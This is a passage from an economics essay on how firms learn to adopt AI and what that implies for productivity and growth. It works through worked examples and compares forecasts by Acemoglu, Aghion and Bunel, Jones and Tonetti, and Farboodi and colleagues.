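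If the expert takes two years to master the new method, and output stays at 78 until then, it takes a little over three years from the switch to make up the lost output. An expert who expects another method to make the new skill useless before then would do better to skip this one. AI systems change much faster than that, but people who can carry their skills from one version to the next don't have to learn again and have less reason to wait.

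The American manufacturing data fit this model, since the older firms, which presumably had the most skill to lose, did worst. But the data are not a direct test of it, because a firm's age is only a rough guide to its skill with old methods, and nobody recorded which firms had considered AI and decided to wait.

Firms may also wait because somebody else may do the experimenting. In 1995 Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig studied Indian farmers who were deciding whether to plant new high-yielding seeds during the Green Revolution. The seeds needed different care from the old ones, and not knowing how to manage them held farmers back from planting them. Farmers made more money from the seeds as they gained experience and as their neighbours did. When they decided how much to plant, they didn't fully consider what the rest of the village would learn.

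Suppose a trial costs a farmer 100, and the lesson is worth 60 to each of five farmers in the village, including the one who runs it. The village gains 300 for a cost of 100, but the farmer who runs the trial loses 40. Each farmer would rather let a neighbour go first, so possibly nobody will run the trial. This is Arrow's incentive problem again, but here a firm can also benefit from postponing a decision it intends to make anyway.

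Owners in the French cotton industry would often have done better to wait before building a mill. Those who built early had to guess at the design and had a high chance of closing, while those who built later could study the mills that had survived. But later owners could do this only because others had built before them.

Waiting for others is less attractive when firms are very different from one another. A hospital may learn little from how a bank uses AI, and possibly not much from another hospital with different records and staff. In that case, it has to do most of the learning itself.

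### How later adopters learn faster

When firms can learn from one another, the first adopters start later, but everyone who follows them benefits. In France, knowledge spread mainly over short distances. English engineers came to Toulouse to build one mill, and afterwards some went to work for other local owners and others set up their own mills. Juhász and colleagues found that in the early years a mill was more productive if it was close to other productive mills. This pattern had disappeared by the 1840s, presumably because owners everywhere had learned what made a good mill.

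The authorities sometimes dealt with the incentive problem directly. In Amiens, a public office paid an English machine builder to equip a mill, and in return the firm had to share its techniques. Other manufacturers came to study the machines, and local workers improved them. In the village example, this would be like the public paying for the trial and making sure that everybody could see the result.

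Software suppliers can now carry lessons between firms much further than was possible for spinning mills, whose owners could hardly rent a better floor plan. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives. The typical firm had added little capital of its own, which the researchers take as a sign that adopting AI mostly means renting intangible capital. A firm that rents a tool for handling insurance claims also benefits from the mistakes earlier customers made with it, if the supplier has corrected them.

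AI may also make it easier for a firm to learn from its own experience. Beraja and Talamàs (2026) point to systems that gather information from across a firm and make it easy to find, which should help firms build organization capital faster. An employee could then find out how another department solved a problem, even without knowing whom to ask. Similarly, McElheran and colleagues found that factories that didn't use AI had about 40% higher output per worker if other factories in the same firm did. This estimate comes from a variant of the method that produced the 44% loss, and it may be just as exaggerated.

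A supplier can't take over all of the learning, because some problems are specific to each firm. Suppose a firm needs 24 months to get a new system working well, 16 of them for problems that every customer has and eight for its own. If the supplier solves all the common problems, a later adopter needs only eight months. Further improvements to the tool won't shorten those eight months unless they also help the firm understand its own work. If the common problems take eight months and the firm's own take 16, solving all the common ones saves only eight months.

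The order in which firms adopt also affects when the gains become visible. Suppose every firm is 2% less productive for the first two years after adopting, and 6% more productive than before adoption from then on. Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up.

| Years | Firms in their first two years | Firms past them | Average effect on productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 5% | 0% | −0.1% |
| 3–4 | 20% | 5% | −0.1% |
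| 5–6 | 50% | 25% | +0.5% |
| 7–8 | 25% | 75% | +4.0% |
| 9–10 | 0% | 100% | +6.0% |

By year 6, three quarters of firms use the technology, but average productivity is only 0.5% higher because most of those firms are still in their first two years of using it. By year 8 the gain is 4%, although the technology hasn't improved and every firm has gone through the same stages. If shared tools let the firms that start in year 5 avoid the early loss and gain 6% immediately, the average gain is already 4.5% in years 5 and 6.

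## What learning implies for economic growth

Several well-known forecasts of AI's effect on growth use the additive benchmark. They estimate which tasks AI will take over, add up the saving on each, and assume the rest of the work stays the same.

Daron Acemoglu published a forecast of total factor productivity in 2024, as did Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Total factor productivity is the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two forecasts' inputs.

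| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that firms would profit from automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value added, adjusted for exposure to AI | 53.5% | 57% |
| Resulting gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The formula multiplies the first four rows. For Acemoglu, 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 gives 0.66%, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. For Aghion and Bunel, 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 gives 6.8%, or about 0.68 points a year. Most of the tenfold difference comes from how widely the forecasts assume firms will use AI. Acemoglu's first two inputs imply that firms will use it for 4.6% of the economy's work, compared with 30% for Aghion and Bunel. The forecasts differ much less on how much AI saves where firms use it.

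*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, uses similar inputs for three scenarios. In these scenarios, AI does 4%, 12% or 30% of tasks by 2030, and total factor productivity is 0.7%, 3.1% or 13.4% higher. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the corresponding GDP gains as 1.6%, 8.3% and 32%. The GDP gains are larger presumably because firms also invest more when productivity rises.

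Other forecasts fall near the lower end of that range. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, half a percentage point more than typical official and private medium-run forecasts.

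### Early savings as a guide to later ones

Acemoglu argued that even 0.66% might be too high, because the evidence on savings came from easy-to-learn tasks, where success is easy to measure, as when a support agent resolves a customer's problem. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on the context, and there may be no objective measure of success. AI systems have less to learn from in such tasks, so early savings would overstate later ones.

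Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* implies the opposite of Acemoglu's conclusion, since automating the first tasks in a job saves little and automating the rest saves more. Both arguments can be right, because Acemoglu's is about how well machines do each task and Trammell's is about how automating one task affects the others.

Suppose a job has ten tasks that each cost 1. Machines first take over the five easy tasks for 0.7 each, and the worker slows to 80% of their former speed on the other five. The job now costs 9.75, a saving of 2.5%. Later, machines take over the five hard tasks for 0.85 each, and the job costs 7.75, a total saving of 22.5%. The second step saves eight times as much as the first, although machines save half as much on each hard task as on each easy one, relative to the original cost of 1.

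A researcher who measured only the easy tasks would find a saving of 30% and forecast too large a saving for the whole job. One who measured the cost of the whole job after the first step and doubled the saving would forecast 5%, which is far too small. So experiments on single tasks could overstate the savings from AI, while data on jobs or firms could understate them.

### When jobs jump but the economy does not

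Productivity gains can be sudden in every job and still gradual across the economy. In an invented example, an economy has 100 jobs of equal size. Each job brings no gain until machines can do a certain share of its tasks, then brings its whole gain at once. Machines start with no tasks and take over another 5% of each job's tasks every year.

The table compares a case where the jobs' thresholds are spread evenly from 40% to 100% with one where they all lie between 75% and 85%.

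| Year | Share of tasks machines can do | Jobs with gains, thresholds spread out | Jobs with gains, thresholds bunched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 60% | 33 | 0 |
| 15 | 75% | 58 | 0 |
| 16 | 80% | 67 | 50 |
| 17 | 85% | 75 | 100 |
| 20 | 100% | 100 | 100 |

If the thresholds are spread out, productivity gains begin after eight years and continue steadily for another twelve. If the thresholds are bunched, the gains begin after fifteen years and all arrive within the next two. An observer in year 8 would see no gains in either case.

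Demirer, Horton and colleagues derive a similar result for firms. In their model, a slight improvement in AI can lead a firm to reorganise its work abruptly, but many such firms together can still have the kind of smooth production function economists use for a whole economy.

The date when each job reaches its threshold matters more than the threshold. If machines could do 80% of a programmer's tasks in 2027 but 80% of a nurse's only in 2045, the productivity gains in the two jobs would come many years apart even if their thresholds were the same. These dates would be closer together if machines could apply what they learned in one job to others. For example, automating bookkeeping, legal assistance and claims handling might require an AI system that can follow one client's affairs over several months. A system that learned to do this in one of these jobs could soon do it in the others.

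Firms' own learning would spread the gains out again. If all 100 jobs reached their thresholds within two years, but firms took from zero to ten years to reorganise, the gains would arrive over about twelve years, with no more than a tenth of them in any one year.

### How weak links slow growth

The illustration treats jobs as independent, but a gain in one job may add little if other jobs limit output. Jones and Tonetti account for this in their forecasts by setting the substitutability across tasks, σ, at 0.3.

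According to estimates from the model, machines in American private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did from 1950 to 2023. Yet if machines had kept doing only the tasks they did in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity. Better machines would have added less and less, because people would still have been doing the other tasks.

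These estimates depend on how quickly automation spread, which Jones and Tonetti measured by using ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines did at different dates. If automation actually spread half as fast as they estimated, the lower bound on machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti then calculate how much output would rise if machines could do some tasks in unlimited quantities:

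output after / output before = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of GDP that those tasks accounted for. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by about 0.9%. Unlimited supplies of all the work that people could do remotely on a computer, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise it by about 19% (their paper gives 18%).

The calculation leaves out what people replaced by machines could produce in other work. In the law office, output doubles from ten contracts a day to twenty only once the drafters move to checking. If people who had done computer work were just as good at the remaining tasks, output of those tasks would rise by up to half, and GDP by up to 78% instead of 19%. The gain therefore depends heavily on how well people can learn different work. Jones and Tonetti's longer-run simulations let workers move but assume they need no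 time to retrain, which probably makes growth look somewhat faster than it would be.

In the simulations, some output pays for research, and research produces ideas that improve machines. Firms then automate more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Whether growth eventually explodes depends on

Φ = (1/3) · (θL + θK · sK/(1 − sK))

Φ is the percentage by which a 1% rise in total output eventually raises output per person, through research and investment. The factor of one third reflects the assumption that ideas get harder to find, so 1% more research spending eventually yields only a third of 1% more ideas. θL and θK are the percentages by which 1% more ideas raise the productivity of people and machines. Capital's share of income, sK, settles at about 0.36 in the baseline case, where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

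Jones and Tonetti set θL at 0.5. If machines improve as they have in private business generally, θK is 4.13 and Φ is about 0.95. Each round of extra growth is then slightly smaller than the last, so growth eventually settles at a steady rate. If machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, θK is 9.96 and Φ is about 2.06. Each round would then be larger than the last, and income would become infinite in finite time.

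*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a set of slides by Jones (2026), contains the newest simulated paths. If AI continues past patterns, income per person is only about 4% higher in 2040 than with steady growth, and about 15% higher in 2060. Growth rises from 2% a year to around 3% towards the end of the century. If all machines improve like computers, growth reaches 13% a year in 2040. Income per person is then 3.2 times its steady-growth level in 2040 and 23.5 times that level in 2050.

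On the slower path, Jones and Tonetti's estimate of the gain by 2060 fell from 19% in the January 2026 version to 13% in the March version. Both figures are small for a forty-year period, so the change doesn't affect the main conclusion. The faster path already looks too early, because it starts in 2020 with growth of 4.7% a year, which the US economy has not sustained since. Its shape could still be right if the acceleration starts later.

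### What happens to the last tasks

Jones and Tonetti also vary whether machines can eventually do the last few tasks. If they can, growth explodes. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth rises for decades and then falls to the rate at which people improve, which is 0.5% a year in the model. When AI continues past patterns, the two paths are almost identical for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from productivity figures from the 2020s which path the economy is on.

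Human learning matters most in the second case. Once machines supply almost unlimited amounts of everything else, growth depends entirely on how quickly people get better at their remaining tasks. If automation removed the junior work where they learn those tasks, and their improvement slowed from 0.5% to 0.2% a year, long-run growth would also fall to 0.2%.

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about the model, predicts at least 30% growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor argues that AI broke with the historical trend about a decade ago, when systems began to carry learning from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of an effect. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, for several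 decades. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and points out that σ hardly matters once the weak links no longer involve human labour.

In one sense the model already includes general learning, because every new idea makes machines better at all tasks by the same percentage. The last tasks take so long to automate because machines start so far behind people at them. On the model's fitted curve, machines' productivity relative to people's is thousands of times lower at the task ranked 99th out of 100 than at the one ranked 90th. If machines gained on people by 3.6% a year and nothing else changed, making up that difference would take more than two centuries.

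But Jones and Tonetti fitted this curve to only four dates, and at the last, 2023, machines did 81% of tasks. The curve's shape for the other 19% is an extrapolation, so Bayesian Investor could be right about those tasks without contradicting the historical data. Progress with robots somewhat supports this view, but the best language model still failed at most of the harder simulated household and factory tasks.

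In a paper with the same title as the slides, Jones argues that growth accelerates only once machines can do the vast majority of weak-link tasks, so the large gains come late. Trammell's account also predicts a late acceleration, but attributes it to lost practice, which Jones's model does not include.

### When data and capital feed each other

Farboodi and colleagues derive explosive growth in a different way. Learning from data cannot make growth accelerate indefinitely when the number of machines is fixed, so they add households that save part of their income and invest it in more machines. They prove that output then grows without bound in finite time, even if returns to additional data diminish steeply and machines wear out quickly.

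A simplified version shows why. Suppose machines do all the work and never wear out. Output is

Y = D^η · K

where D is the stock of data, K is the number of machines and η is the returns to data. Each unit of output adds one unit of data, and households invest a share v of output in machines. If K starts at v times D, it stays in that proportion, and data grow according to

dD/dt = v · D^(1+η)

The exponent is above 1 for any positive η, so the percentage growth rate rises as data accumulate. Without investment, K would be constant and the exponent would be only η. More data make each machine more productive, and higher output allows more investment in machines, which then produce more data.

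If output starts by growing at a rate of g, it becomes infinite after (1 + η)/(η · g) years.

| Initial growth in output | Time until output is unbounded, η = 0.2 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 300 years | 150 years |
| 5% a year | 120 years | 60 years |
| 10% a year | 60 years | 30 years |

"Finite time" can thus mean centuries. With η at 0.2 and initial growth of 2%, growth takes 150 years to reach 4%, and it exceeds 20% only in the last thirty years before the explosion. The example leaves out research and any improvement in chips that doesn't come from data, either of which would make the explosion come sooner. Output can't become infinite, so the result means that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model, such as a shortage of energy, stopped it.

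### Why the two models differ

Farboodi and colleagues' result holds even when tasks are complements, as they are in Jones and Tonetti's model, because machines eventually do almost all of them. The difference in speed between the two models therefore doesn't come from assuming that machines can easily replace scarce tasks. The models differ in other ways.

| | Jones and Tonetti | Farboodi and colleagues, with investment |
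|---|---|---|
| Why machines improve | Research produces ideas, which get harder to find | Production yields data, which never go out of date |
| The hardest tasks | Machines start far behind and may never catch up | All tasks are equally hard |
| Human productivity | Grows by 0.5% a year | Stays constant |
| Timing | Simulated with numbers fitted to US history | Not given |

Whether growth becomes explosive depends most on how a model treats the hardest tasks. Jones and Tonetti also get explosive growth if machines eventually learn every task. Farboodi and colleagues assume in this part of their paper that all tasks are alike, so none can lag behind. If some essential tasks produced no usable data, they would become weak links and limit growth. Farboodi and colleagues call their version the most pessimistic case because it leaves out data sharing between tasks, but its assumption that all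 tasks are equally hard is optimistic.

### What the figures show so far

The statistics do not show explosive growth. US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve attribute the rise mainly to factors that predate generative AI. They judge AI's effect to be small so far but think large and lasting effects are likely.

Imas disagrees about the recent data and interprets a large upward revision in early 2026 as a sign of gains from AI. The revision shows that productivity grew faster than economists had thought, but it doesn't show that AI was the cause.

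*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives, about nine in ten of whom had seen no effect of AI on their firm's productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, and those in the United States expected 2.25%.

The 1.4% gain that the executives expect over three years is a little under half a percentage point a year. This is much closer to Aghion and Bunel's forecast than to Acemoglu's, although the executives were asked about sales per employee rather than total factor productivity. About half of the expected gain comes from employing fewer people, since the executives predicted a 0.8% rise in output and a 0.7% fall in employment. Executives know their own firms well, but they may be no better than anyone else at predicting what AI will be able to do in 2028.

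Companies' statements to investors are more encouraging. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls, even though the effects aren't clear in aggregate data. This may be early evidence of gains, but executives also have good reason to tell investors that expensive technology is paying off.

### Why different accounts fit the same record

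At least three accounts predict weak figures like these in the first few years. AI may bring only small gains because it helps with few tasks or because firms adopt it slowly. The gains may be convex, with most of the benefit still to come. Or, as in the J-curve, firms may be reorganising in ways that lower measured productivity now and raise it later.

Aggregate statistics could quickly reveal a large increase in productivity growth from AI, but a small one could take decades to detect. If productivity growth normally varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, economists would need about 36 years of data to reliably detect an extra half a point a year, even if they knew exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI. They would need about one year of data to detect an extra three points.

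Comparisons between firms would be more useful, especially if researchers recorded how much of its work each firm had automated and how long ago. The next table uses invented numbers to show how the predictions differ. Each figure is a firm's measured productivity relative to similar firms that don't use AI.

| Firm's use of AI | Small, steady gains | Convex gains | Delayed measured gains |
|---|---|---|---|
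| Automated half of its tasks a year ago | +2% | 0% | −2% |
| Automated half of its tasks five years ago | +2% | 0% | +6% |
| Automated nearly all of its tasks a year ago | +4% | +15% | −4% |

If the gains from automation are convex, productivity should rise sharply as firms automate the last tasks, and waiting alone shouldn't help much. If the gains are delayed because firms need time to reorganise, productivity should rise with time even at firms that automate nothing more. Researchers would have to compare early and late adopters in the same year, because otherwise they could mistake the effects of better AI models for the benefits of reorganising. They would also have to allow for the possibility that well-run firms automate more.

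Records of how employees spend their time would also show whether firms are making the hidden investment that the J-curve account requires.

Few firms have used generative AI for five years or automated nearly all of their tasks, so most of this evidence doesn't exist yet. AI companies are probably closest to the bottom row. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed fits the convex account, but the steady capability index at Google DeepMind does not.
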